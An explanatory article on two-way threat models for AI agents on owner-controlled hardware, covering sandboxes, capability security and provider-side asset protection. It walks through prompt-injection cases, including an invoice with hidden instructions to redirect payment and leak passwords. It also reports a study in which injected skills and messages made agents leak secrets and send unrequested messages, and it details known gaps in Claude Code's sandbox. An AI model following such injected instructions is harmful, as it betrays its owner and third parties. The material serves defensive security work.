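# Two-way threat models for AI agents on hardware the owner controls

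## Two parties who may each need protection from the other

A local AI agent is a program that runs on its owner's computer and uses a language model to carry out tasks. The best known, OpenClaw, came out in November 2025 and works with its user's files, shell commands, mail, calendars and web accounts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 OpenClaw was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub and had more than 100 published vulnerabilities.

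Most security research on AI agents that run on owner-controlled hardware is about protecting owners from the agents. The agents' makers may have the opposite worry, because their models, instructions and keys end up on a machine the owner controls. A two-way threat model covers what the agent might do to the owner, what the owner might do to the agent, and how strong an attacker each defence can withstand.

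### A mail assistant and its parts

Suppose a laptop runs an assistant that reads its owner's new mail each morning, files the attachments, drafts replies and looks up flights when a message calls for travel. The company that makes the assistant (the provider) has written it a long set of unpublished instructions. An airline booking service has also issued an access token, a string of characters that lets anyone who presents it use the service's fare database. The instructions and the token came with the installation, so both are stored on the owner's disk with the mail.

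The assistant has four parts. The model takes in text and produces text, which may include a request to use a tool. The tools are programs that read a file, send a message or query the fare database. Stored memory holds what the assistant keeps between sessions. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) also counts the agent's standing instructions and configuration as lasting state, since both shape its later behaviour. The runtime is an ordinary program that connects the other three. When a message arrives, the runtime fetches the relevant memory, combines it with the instructions, the tool descriptions and the message, and passes the text to the model. If the reply includes a tool request, the runtime runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

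The model can run on the owner's machine or on the provider's servers. When everything runs locally, the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are stored on the owner's disk, and the assistant can read and file mail without a network connection. When the model runs on the provider's servers, the runtime, tools and memory are still local, but the runtime sends each text to the provider. The owner then has no access to the weights, and the provider can refuse a request or close an account. The provider also receives a copy of any mail included in the text.

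Even when an agent's model runs remotely, the owner can tamper with the rest of the agent. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that run on a malicious host and call a remote model. Such a host can swap in a different model, alter the model's inputs, and fabricate or withhold its outputs. The paper's typical host is a hosting company that cheats its customers, but a laptop owner has the same powers over a runtime on the laptop.

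### What each side may lose

The owner stands to lose whatever the runtime can reach. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) list the shell, the file system, the browser, stored passwords and keys, and messaging applications. They add that every component runs with the full privileges of the user who launched it, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any of them. The mail assistant could therefore delete a folder, leak a contract or spend money through a saved account.

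This may happen by mistake, or because an attacker has used prompt injection, which means planting text in something like an email that the model follows as if it were an instruction. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) sorts such an attacker's goals into stealing secrets and files, planting behaviour that persists, and using up the owner's computing time or budget. It adds a fourth goal that can overlap with any of these, which is to take actions that carry the owner's authority, such as sending a colleague a message in the owner's name.

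The assets on the agent's side belong to several people and firms. "Protecting the agent" is shorthand for protecting those people and firms, and it does not imply that the program has interests of its own.

| Asset on the owner's machine | Whose interest it mainly is | What a loss would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, if local | The model's provider | The owner copies or resells the model |
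| Instructions and agent code | The agent's provider, and partly the owner | A competitor copies them, or an attacker tailors an injection to them |
| Access tokens and keys | The service that issued them | Someone queries the fare database outside the agent |
| Safety behaviour | The provider and outsiders, sometimes the owner | The owner removes a refusal |
| Intact memory | The owner, and anyone who relies on the agent's records | Someone edits the memory or puts back an old copy |

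The provider needs protection from the owner only where their interests conflict, and they conflict less than the word "adversary" suggests. Keeping the agent's instructions secret protects the provider's trade secret, but it also protects the owner. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that even a partial leak makes tailored prompt injection easier. Some safety behaviour also protects the owner, who has no reason to remove an agent's refusal to obey commands hidden in an email. But an owner who wants to send fraudulent mail does have a reason to remove the agent's refusal to write it, which protects strangers.

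Companies that sell AI to run on customers' premises have begun to describe the problem this way. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) tells customers that they and the model's provider now share the risk. It also warns that a disconnected installation cannot count on live detection, policy updates or revocation from the cloud. The all-local mail assistant is in the same position.

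### Four levels of owner power

How much the agent's side can keep depends on how far the owner is able and willing to go. Four levels matter:

- With an ordinary account, the owner opens files and runs programs under the same login as the agent. This is often enough to read the agent's instructions and memory, which OpenClaw-style agents keep in plain text files.
- With root, the administrator level of the operating system, the owner can read and change all ordinary software on the machine, including the working memory of a running program.
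- With physical access and cheap tools, the owner can also open the case, move the disk to another computer, attach wires to the circuit board or disturb a chip's power supply.
- With a hardware laboratory, the owner can strip a chip down, watch its circuits at work and rewire them.

Root access gives more control on some devices than on others. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI models that Apple ships inside its operating systems, distinguishes root on a stock device from control of the boot process. Root is enough to read every model file, but an attacker needs control of the boot process to overwrite system files, because the device checks a cryptographic seal over them when it starts. Where the owner can turn such checks off, as on many personal computers, root is enough for both reading and overwriting. Of the 1,137 model files the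 researchers collected, 368 exposed learned parameters to anyone who could read the file, with no encryption that their analyser recognised.

The two physical levels go back to older work on smartcards. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) repeat an IBM classification of attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and show that the classes blur easily. They exposed a smartcard's processor, still in working order, with US$30 of supplies from a pharmacy. A workstation that cuts and redraws a chip's wiring cost several million dollars at the time, but people with small budgets could rent hours on one, and students sometimes got access through their projects. Anderson and Kuhn treat unsupervised access to the device as the deciding factor. A bank can prevent such access by keeping its security hardware in a watched room, but a laptop's owner has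 it for years.

Attackers can gain these levels of access too. Malicious software that obtains the administrator password has root access, and a thief has physical access, so a barrier against the owner may also protect the owner's data from both.

### Confidentiality, integrity, freshness, availability

Confidentiality means that people without permission cannot learn the data. Integrity means that they cannot alter the data or the program without someone noticing. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI systems on mobile devices, a confidentiality failure exposes the model to unauthorised reuse, while an integrity failure makes the device compute with a model the attacker has modified.

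Freshness means that data is the latest version, not an old copy put back. Data can have integrity without being fresh. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a report for the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of an eavesdropper who captures an agent's "buy order" and sends it again several times. Every copy is genuine, but the agent buys more than its user intended. Stored memory has the same weakness. For example, if the mail assistant may make ten free fare searches a month and records the count in its memory, the owner can reset the count to zero by copying the memory folder on the first of the month and restoring it after the tenth search, which engineers call a rollback. A digital signature over the record would still verify, because the restored copy is unaltered.

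Availability means that the program runs and answers when someone needs it. The agent's side cannot guarantee this against an owner, however limited the owner's power, because the owner can stop the program, pull the network cable or cut the electricity, and encryption cannot prevent any of these. Designers of protected agents accept this limit. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which shields a model's weights inside a phone's processor, leaves denial of service out of scope because such attacks do not reveal the model. Grigor and colleagues make no guarantee about outputs that the host never delivers.

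The owner's power to stop the agent usually does the provider little harm, since an owner who switches the assistant off loses the use of it. It does more harm when outsiders rely on the agent to report something, or when the owner chooses which outputs to pass on. An owner who runs an agent twenty times and forwards only the answer they like gives the recipient a slanted picture without forging anything. Grigor and colleagues call this cherry-picking and leave a full defence to future work. Being able to stop the agent also protects the owner, who can shut down the machine if the agent starts deleting files.

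### The malicious host in the 1990s

Researchers encountered both directions of the problem in the 1990s while working on mobile agents, programs that could suspend themselves on one networked computer, travel to another with their data, and resume there. A computer that accepted such a program faced the malicious-code problem, in which the program might steal or cause damage. The person who sent the program faced the malicious-host problem, in which the computer running it might spy on it or falsify its work. Jansen and Karygiannis noted that a host can watch every instruction an agent executes and terminate it without notice.

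Most of the effort went into the first problem. In the late 1990s, Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán wrote in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* that protecting agents from the machines that run them was "largely ignored". In a later survey, *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle judged it the hardest security problem that mobile agents raise.

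In *Security for Mobile Agents*, Farmer, Guttman and Swarup (1996) sorted security requirements by whether they could be met. They assumed the general case, in which competitors or adversaries buy and maintain many of the hosts. Their "interpreter" is the program on the host that executes the agent, roughly what is now called a runtime.

| Verdict | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Impossible | Establishing that the interpreter is free of tampering; making a host run the agent correctly, run it to the end, or send it on as asked; keeping its code and data private; giving it a key it can use on an untrusted host; private communication between agents; telling an agent from its clone |
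| Easy | Identifying the agent's author and sender; detecting changes to its code; encrypting it in transit between willing hosts; letting a host decide what a visiting agent may access |
| Possible but not easy | Languages in which every program is safe; authority that changes with the agent's state; tests for whether that state is safe; a sender's control over which hosts may act for the agent |

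Protecting the host from the agent is on either the easy list or the list of hard but feasible research. Every impossible item requires an untrusted host to do, or refrain from doing, something that only the host controls. For example, a sender cannot rely on a utility on the host to detect tampering by comparing the interpreter with the original, because the host's operator could have altered that utility and any other used to check it. Test programs do not help either, because a competent cheat changes the results only in rare cases that matter. The agent's code cannot keep secrets from the host, because the interpreter must read the code to run it.

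Their main example is a flight search in which an agent collects fares from one airline's server and then moves to a competitor's. The second server can raise the first airline's fares in the agent's data, or make the program skip to the branch that buys from the second airline. The first server can change the number of seats wanted from two to 100, so that the agent fills up the competitor's cheap flight. Farmer and colleagues propose sealing the parts of the agent that never change and making critical decisions on a neutral computer. The example also connects the two problems, since an honest agent with corrupted data becomes a danger to the next machine that runs it. For a local agent, that machine is the owner's laptop the next time the runtime loads whatever is in memory.

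Developers are now routinely advised not to treat a secret, such as a key, as confidential if every copy of an app contains it, because any user can inspect a copy and learn it. This advice appears in *OAuth 2.0 for Native Apps* (Denniss and Bradley, 2017), an internet standards document on how applications log in to services. The booking service's token in the mail assistant is such a secret if the provider ships the same one to everybody.

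However, according to a footnote in the 1996 paper, a sender who has some assurance about the host's hardware and operating system can make sure that a valid version of a program runs there. Much of the later work on protecting agents is meant to provide that assurance through special hardware, while proposals to compute with encrypted functions are meant to work without it.

### The owner is underneath

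The verdicts were lopsided because the owner controls the bottom of the computer's stack and the agent runs near the top. The processor starts the firmware, the firmware loads the operating system, the operating system runs the agent's runtime, and the runtime supplies the model's input. On an ordinary machine, each layer can read and change the layers above it and controls what information reaches them.

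An owner who wants to restrain an agent can therefore put the check in a layer below it. Current agents make poor use of that option. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) finds that whatever the model outputs runs at a single privilege level, the user's, and concludes that any real defence must be a checkpoint outside the model. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular agents and saw several protections fail, but also found that well-established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the weaknesses. Some risks remain, since an agent with permission to send mail can send the wrong mail, but the owner has a reliable layer in which to build defences.

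The provider cannot rely on a tamper check inside the runtime, because the check depends on an operating system that the owner can modify, and the owner can make the check report success. Defences built for owners assume that the attacker does not control the host. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime that enforces policies on agents, does not defend against a compromised host, kernel or user account, and the attackers that Pirch and colleagues consider have no direct access to the host. This assumption is reasonable for systems that protect the person who controls the host. When that person is the adversary, protection has to rely on something outside their control, such as a part of the processor that root cannot read, a computer somewhere else, or encryption that holds while the machine computes on the data.

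## Operating-system sandboxes around a local agent

A sandbox limits which files, devices and network addresses an agent can reach, and enforces those limits from a layer below the agent. It protects only the owner, because the owner can use root access to look inside it or switch it off.

### From tool request to system call

Suppose the mail assistant's model outputs a request to run a shell command that copies an attachment into the contracts folder. The request is only text until the runtime extracts the command, creates a new process (a running program with its own memory) and starts a shell in it. The shell then starts the copying program.

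That program cannot access the disk directly. It has to request access from the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a system call. To open a file, it puts the call's number and the memory address of the file's name in the processor's registers, then executes an instruction that hands control to the kernel. The kernel finds the file, checks whether the user's account may open it, and if so returns a handle for reading or writing. Network connections also use system calls, one to create a connection point and another to link it to an address.

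Because the agent runs under the owner's account, it passes this check for nearly every file the owner has. A sandbox adds stricter checks along the same path. These apply to any program the command starts, whether the command came from a mistake or an attacker's email.

### Rules attached to a process

The lightest sandboxes leave the program on the owner's ordinary system and attach rules to its process, and any process it starts inherits them. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one for AI agents that combines the Linux features seccomp and Landlock. Both sets of restrictions take effect on a new process before it loads any untrusted code.

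When the program later makes a system call, seccomp first compares the call's number and simple arguments with a list, then blocks the call, allows it or passes it to a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox. Once the kernel has identified the file or port the call concerns, Landlock blocks access to anything outside the permitted folders and ports. If the assistant's command tries to open the owner's stored login keys, seccomp may allow the call because nearly every program opens files, but Landlock blocks it.

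A seccomp filter cannot safely check file names, because the system call contains only a pointer to the name. Another part of the program could change the name after the check but before the kernel reads it. Network addresses carry the same risk. Sandlock's supervisor avoids it by copying the network address, checking the copy and making the connection itself.

Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, uses kernel features called namespaces to give a process its own view of files, processes and network interfaces. A folder left out of that view appears not to exist, and a process with an empty network namespace has no route to outside networks. On Apple computers, the Seatbelt framework has the kernel check a process's operations against a written policy.

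These kernel rules work with numeric addresses and ports, so they cannot easily allow one website and block another. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, handles this with a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. Sandboxed commands can reach the network only through this proxy, which checks each requested hostname against a list of approved hosts. The proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, so a malicious program may be able to name an approved host and reach a different one.

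### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own set of system files and restricts it with namespaces, limits on memory and processor time, and usually a seccomp filter. Docker is the best-known tool for running containers. System calls from inside a container still go to the owner's kernel, so the kernel remains exposed to the program. Google's gVisor reduces that exposure by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the owner's kernel.

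A hypervisor, the software that divides a computer into virtual machines, can run the agent in a guest system with its own kernel and virtual disk. The guest's kernel, rather than the host's, handles the agent's request to open a file, and it can reach the owner's files only in folders the owner has shared. An agent that gains root in the guest controls only the guest, and would have to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or its virtual devices to break into the host. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly.

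The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng's comparison.

| Barrier | What must work correctly | Start-up time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | The owner's kernel, the sandbox launcher, any supervisor or proxy, and the rules | About 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for bubblewrap | Rules are too broad, or a helper program runs outside them |
| Container | The owner's kernel, the container software and its settings | About 300 ms for Docker without root, 200 ms for gVisor | A kernel flaw, or a shared folder or control channel that leads back to the host |
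| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, its virtual devices and the host programs that serve the guest | About 100 ms for the microVM Firecracker, longer for a full machine | A shared folder or host program gives the guest more than the owner intended |

Start-up time matters most when an agent creates a new sandbox for every command, since an agent that keeps one container open waits for start-up only once. Wang and Zheng also measured runtime overhead on a workstation. A database ran as fast under Sandlock as without it, but reached only about 76% of that speed in Docker. Sending network traffic through the supervisor added about 35 microseconds to a round trip, which is trivial next to a model call that takes a tenth of a second or more. These are preliminary tests by Sandlock's own developers, and their ten checks of whether the sandbox blocks what it should covered simple cases and did not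 include a determined attacker.

Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of scope and recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) also treats containers as weaker than microVMs but does not settle how Seatbelt compares, because that depends on the threat model. Researchers have found ways to escape sandboxes in shipped products.

### Claude Code's sandbox and its gaps

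Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how the company's defences changed. Claude Code, which runs on a developer's own machine, at first read files freely but asked for approval before every write, shell command or network connection. Within weeks users were approving prompts with less care, so Anthropic added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can read files and write within the project folder, but cannot use the network by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, but Anthropic does not report how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

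Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. The built-in file and web tools follow permission rules that the program itself enforces. MCP servers, which offer extra tools to a model, and hooks, which are commands set to run at particular moments, both run with the user's full access.

Sandboxed commands can also read almost the entire computer by default, including files that hold passwords and keys. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually after a prompt or an automated review. Owners can change all of these defaults, which exist to keep ordinary development work from breaking. For unattended work with permission prompts switched off, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* tells users to run the entire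 program inside a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the same sandbox.

According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the company's coding agent, Codex, instead applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, and there is a Windows version of the sandbox. Claude Code has no sandbox on Windows unless the user runs it inside a Linux environment. In Codex's default mode, network access stays off until the user enables it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

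Claude Code can also keep a key away from sandboxed commands by giving them a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in requests to approved hosts. If the mail assistant worked this way, a hijacked command could use the booking service's token but not copy it, although the owner could still copy it.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer downloads someone else's project to review it, and its settings file defines a hook. Claude Code read those settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the attacker's hook ran immediately. The other cases were similar. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project's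 configuration. A sandbox around shell commands would not have stopped the hook, because hooks run outside it.

### Cowork's virtual machine and its move to the cloud

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Many of its users cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic did not want to rely on them to approve exceptions to the sandbox. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, including the agent loop, which calls the model and carries out its requests. The virtual machine could access only two folders on the host, one chosen by the user and one containing Claude settings. Login credentials stayed in the host's password store. No program outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception, whereas Claude Code has an outer process that decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox.

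When the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, and could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, because inside the virtual machine they were hard to audit, broke when it was updated, and sometimes needed host programs such as databases.

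Anthropic judges that moving the loop to the host reduced security only a little, since the virtual machine still confines any code the agent runs. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists other work that the loop does directly on the host, such as reading and writing files in connected folders and fetching web pages. The application's permission system, rather than the hypervisor, limits that work. The owner has to trust this extra code, and Anthropic has found that standard hypervisors and system-call filters held up while its own custom components failed.

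By October 2026, Cowork had moved most of its work to Anthropic's servers, where new sessions ran by default. Local sessions remained only for existing desktop installations, and on the Pro and Max plans only for tasks started on the device before October 6, 2026. Each cloud session has a sandbox that Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The agent reaches local files through the Claude application on the user's computer, which allows access only to folders the user has connected.

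In a cloud session, the agent's shell commands don't run on the owner's machine, but any local files it opens go to Anthropic's servers for processing. Anthropic also controls the runtime, so the owner can't inspect or alter it. This solves much of the provider's side of the problem, but only because the agent no longer runs locally.

### Four agents under attack

Pirch and colleagues examined how many operating-system defences open-source assistants have adopted. They chose the most popular project of each of four types. OpenClaw is the feature-rich original, IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, and Nanobot is a deliberately small agent with a core loop of under 6,000 lines. NemoClaw, which Nvidia makes, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

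| Mechanism | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Fixed, narrow tool interface | Partly present in NemoClaw, though a trusted tool can still be replaced |
| Isolation between tasks | Absent from all four; successive tools share one model context |
| Sandboxing | Absent by default from OpenClaw; optional in Nanobot; covers some tools in IronClaw and the whole agent in NemoClaw |
| Permissions for each tool | Limited; IronClaw has four broad permissions |
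| Network filtering | A list of permitted addresses for IronClaw's tools; wider filtering in NemoClaw |
| Protected logs | Mostly absent; a malicious add-on can overwrite most agents' logs |
| Separation of data from instructions | No robust solution in any agent |

The researchers then ran 16 attacks. The attacker either supplied a malicious skill (an add-on that teaches the agent a task and may include programs) or sent messages as a contact the agent already accepted. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that the researchers reset before every test, while a kernel monitor watched for the targeted file change or connection. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. All four agents used the same Qwen model and mostly default settings, but the researchers turned on Nanobot's optional sandbox.

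The table counts successful attacks. Some attacks did not apply to IronClaw or Nanobot because those agents lacked the relevant feature.

| Defence under test | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 2 | 2 | 0 (1 not applicable) | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users and tasks | 5 | 5 | 3 (2 not applicable) | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
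| Network filtering | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logging | 2 | 2 | 1 (1 not applicable) | 0 (1 not applicable) | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Sandboxes did well against the attacks they are meant to stop, such as stealing credentials from the owner's home folder or rewriting the agent's own program. Across the three sandboxed agents, only two of 15 such attacks worked, and Pirch and colleagues trace both to minor mistakes. But 11 attacks worked against NemoClaw, which sandboxes the whole agent. Most of these did not need to leave the sandbox, because the agent's memory, its conversations with other users and its ability to send messages were all inside. All four agents gave one user's secrets to another and sent unrequested messages to outsiders.

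The researchers repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models. With GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, although the researchers did not tailor their prompts to get around the model's refusals. IronClaw's results changed in only one case, when GPT-5.5 blacked out part of a secret before returning it. OpenClaw's safety therefore depended heavily on whether the model refused, while IronClaw blocked the same attacks with every model tested.

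### How many users run a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently ran the agent in an isolated environment, seven had stopped and 35 (51.5%) had never done so. Among the 35, 21 had never considered it and nine thought it was not worth the effort. Current and former users of isolated environments most often complained about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work and sharing files with the host.

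The sample was small and came from Prasakis's professional contacts, a Zurich startup community and Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects that a smaller share of ordinary users have run an agent in an isolated environment. But seven of the 35 said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, so some people counted as never having used an isolated environment may have had partial protection.

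Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on Macs, to remove the obstacles that users reported. It starts a small Linux guest, shares the current folder automatically and keeps Claude's login credentials on the host, where a proxy adds them to outgoing requests. SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests of built-in features, as did Docker Sandboxes, Docker's own microVM product. Three other microVM tools passed 12 each. SideKernel did better at sharing files and Docker Sandboxes at controlling the network.

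The tests check whether features exist but don't measure speed or resistance to attack. Prasakis both wrote and scored the software, which has had no formal security review. Some of its convenient features carry risk. An agent can damage anything in the shared folder, and SideKernel automatically makes network services that start in the guest available on the host. Because the agent runs in Linux, it cannot test Mac software.

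### What a sandbox cannot do

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but it cannot check whether the agent uses that access as the owner wants. The mail assistant needs to write to the contracts folder to file attachments, and the same permission lets it overwrite a signed contract. It needs network access to look up flights, and data can leave through an approved address, as happened with Cowork. A stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, has the same limitation and can also hide the agent's activity from the owner's security software.

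Some sandboxes can undo part of the damage an agent does. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can hold a command's file changes in a separate area until the owner accepts or discards them. It cannot do this for network traffic, so the owner cannot take back a message once it has been sent.

The rules may also be wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that enforcing a policy correctly does not show that the policy matches what the user meant, and describes checking that match as an open research problem. The right rules for the mail assistant change from one message to the next. It needs the fare database for a travel request but not for an invoice, and a fixed sandbox grants it the same access for both.

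## Capabilities: authority granted for one task

An owner could instead give the mail assistant separate permissions for each task and withdraw them when the task ends. Ordinary operating systems make this hard because the kernel checks which account a program runs under, not which task it is doing. The program uses the account's authority without selecting it, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority. The paper compares it to a door that needs no key and opens by itself when the right person walks up.

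### The confused deputy

Ambient authority causes trouble when a program works for more than one party. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case, which happened some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the debugging output file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

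Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources and could not indicate which one it was using. It should have used Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output. Checking file names inside the compiler would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to send output to that directory. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. By then the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

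The mail assistant can make the same mistake, because it acts with its owner's authority on messages that strangers write. A stranger cannot open the owner's tax return, but can send an email that names the file and asks for a copy. Prompt injection makes the problem worse than it was at Tymshare, because the customer there could choose only the file name, while the sender of an email can also choose what the assistant tries to do with the file.

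### One request under two systems

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* traces the alternative to a 1966 design by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn for computers that run several people's programs at once. In that design, each computation has a list of capabilities. A capability both identifies one object, such as a segment of memory, and grants specific rights over it, such as reading or writing. The program uses a capability by giving its position in the list, and cannot forge one because the operating system keeps the list.

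An access-control list, by contrast, belongs to the resource and states which accounts may use it. Programs refer to the resource by a name that carries no rights. Miller and Shapiro show the difference with `cp` and `cat`, two Unix commands that can both copy a file. Suppose the assistant wants to copy an attachment into the contracts folder.

The shell passes `cp` two file names as text. To open each file, `cp` calls the kernel, which checks the file's permissions against the owner's account. Because `cp` has to work with any names the owner might type, it needs access to every file the owner can use.

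The shell can open the input and output files before `cat` starts and give the program two file descriptors, which are numbers that refer to entries in a table the kernel keeps for each process. `cat` reads from one and writes to the other without handling a file name, so it needs no other authority. On current systems it still runs with the owner's full authority, but a capability system would give it only the two descriptors.

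The same change would have protected Tymshare's billing file. The compiler would have held a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have supplied one for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two approaches are fundamentally different. Some textbooks treat them as equivalent because one table of users and resources can describe both. Confusion is still possible with capabilities. Miller and colleagues point out that a program can use the wrong party's authority if it tries every key it holds until one works.

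### Granting, weakening, passing on and revoking

A program grants a capability by including it in a message to another program or by supplying it to a new program at startup. It can weaken the capability first, for example by giving read-only access to a file that it can also change. Anthropic similarly lets users share folders with Cowork's virtual machine as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Access to these folders still depends on names, so a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) inside an approved folder can lead outside it if the software checks the path before following the link.

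A program that receives a capability can pass it on only to a program it already has a capability to contact. An owner can therefore confine an untrusted program by never giving it, or anything it can communicate with, a route to the outside.

Revocation takes an extra step because nobody can directly remove a capability that a program already holds. The owner's software creates a forwarder, a small object that relays requests to the file. The software gives the agent a capability for the forwarder and keeps a separate control over the forwarder. When the task ends, the software uses this control to make the forwarder drop its reference to the file. The agent's capability then no longer gives access to the file, and neither does any copy the agent has passed on. Revocation does not take back data the agent has already read.

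These controls work only if the system keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data. Some systems use secret strings as capabilities, such as access tokens and API keys (which identify a customer to an online service), and anyone who can send text can pass one on. Secret strings are a poor fit for language models, because a model can repeat any text in its input. A runtime can avoid this problem by holding the real capability itself and showing the model only a label such as "invoice 1", the way Claude Code does with its placeholder keys.

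### How far a hijacked program can reach

Besides any capabilities it has when the system starts, a program can gain one in only three ways:

- Creation: it makes a new object and receives the first reference to it.
- Endowment: whoever creates the program supplies the capability at the start.
- Introduction: another program that can already reach both the recipient and the resource sends the capability in a message.

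Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity", and an owner can use it to limit the damage in advance. The owner can draw every program and resource as a point and every capability as a line between two points. If no chain of lines connects the agent to the tax folder, the agent cannot gain access to that folder, whatever an attacker makes it do. This holds as long as the underlying system enforces the rules, and it does not cover covert signals, such as information one program conveys to another through the timing of its actions.

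If a chain exists, the answer is only "maybe", and the owner has to look at the programs along it. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which includes what it can get other programs to do. An agent may lack permission to use a bank account but have permission to contact a payment program that can use it. If that program carries out any transfer the agent requests, the agent has authority over the whole account. If it will make only one fixed payment, the agent's authority is limited to that payment.

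### Paying one invoice

Suppose a plumber emails the owner an invoice for €240, and the owner asks the assistant to pay it. The invoice contains hidden instructions for the assistant to send €5,000 to a different account and forward the owner's stored passwords.

| | Ordinary user account | Capabilities for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything the owner can read or change | This invoice, read-only |
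| Payee | Anyone the saved banking session can pay | The plumber |
| Amount | Up to the bank's limit | €240 |
| Number of payments | Any number until the session ends | One |
| Other powers | Mail, stored passwords, the shell and the agent's own memory | Reporting back to the owner |
| Worst outcome | The attacker takes the money and passwords, and plants instructions for later sessions | The plumber receives €240 too early or not at all, or the owner receives a false report |

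To set up the second column, the owner selects the invoice and confirms the payee and the amount. A small payment program, which runs outside the agent and holds the bank login, creates an object with a single operation, "pay". The runtime then starts a fresh agent process with one capability to read the invoice and another to call "pay". When the agent calls "pay", the payment program marks the payment as used, sends €240 to the plumber and refuses any further request. The hidden instructions cannot redirect the money, because "pay" does not accept a payee or an amount.

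The payment details have to come from a source the attacker does not control. If the runtime copied the payee and amount from the invoice, a forged invoice would still result in paying the forger. If the agent's model runs remotely, the connection to it also needs a narrow capability, so that the agent cannot use that connection to send files elsewhere.

The payment program has to be separate from the agent. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming messages. An attacker who took over the message-handling code could therefore bypass a spending limit enforced at that level.

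### What seL4 proves

Any guarantee from capabilities depends on the software that enforces them. The strongest evidence for such software concerns seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to the few functions that must run in the processor's privileged mode). Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the microkernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

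When seL4 starts, it gives the first process capabilities to all free memory. That process divides the memory among the others and determines which of them can communicate. A program can derive a new capability with the same rights or fewer, delegate it to another program and later revoke it.

Mathematicians and engineers have written proofs about seL4 that a computer checks. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists the properties they cover:

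| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The kernel's C code does exactly what its specification states |
| Binary correctness | The compiled machine code matches the C code, so users need not trust the compiler |
| Integrity | A program cannot change data without authorisation |
| Availability | A program cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources |
| Confidentiality | A program cannot learn another's information without authorisation |
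| Correct initialisation | The system starts with the capabilities its developer described |

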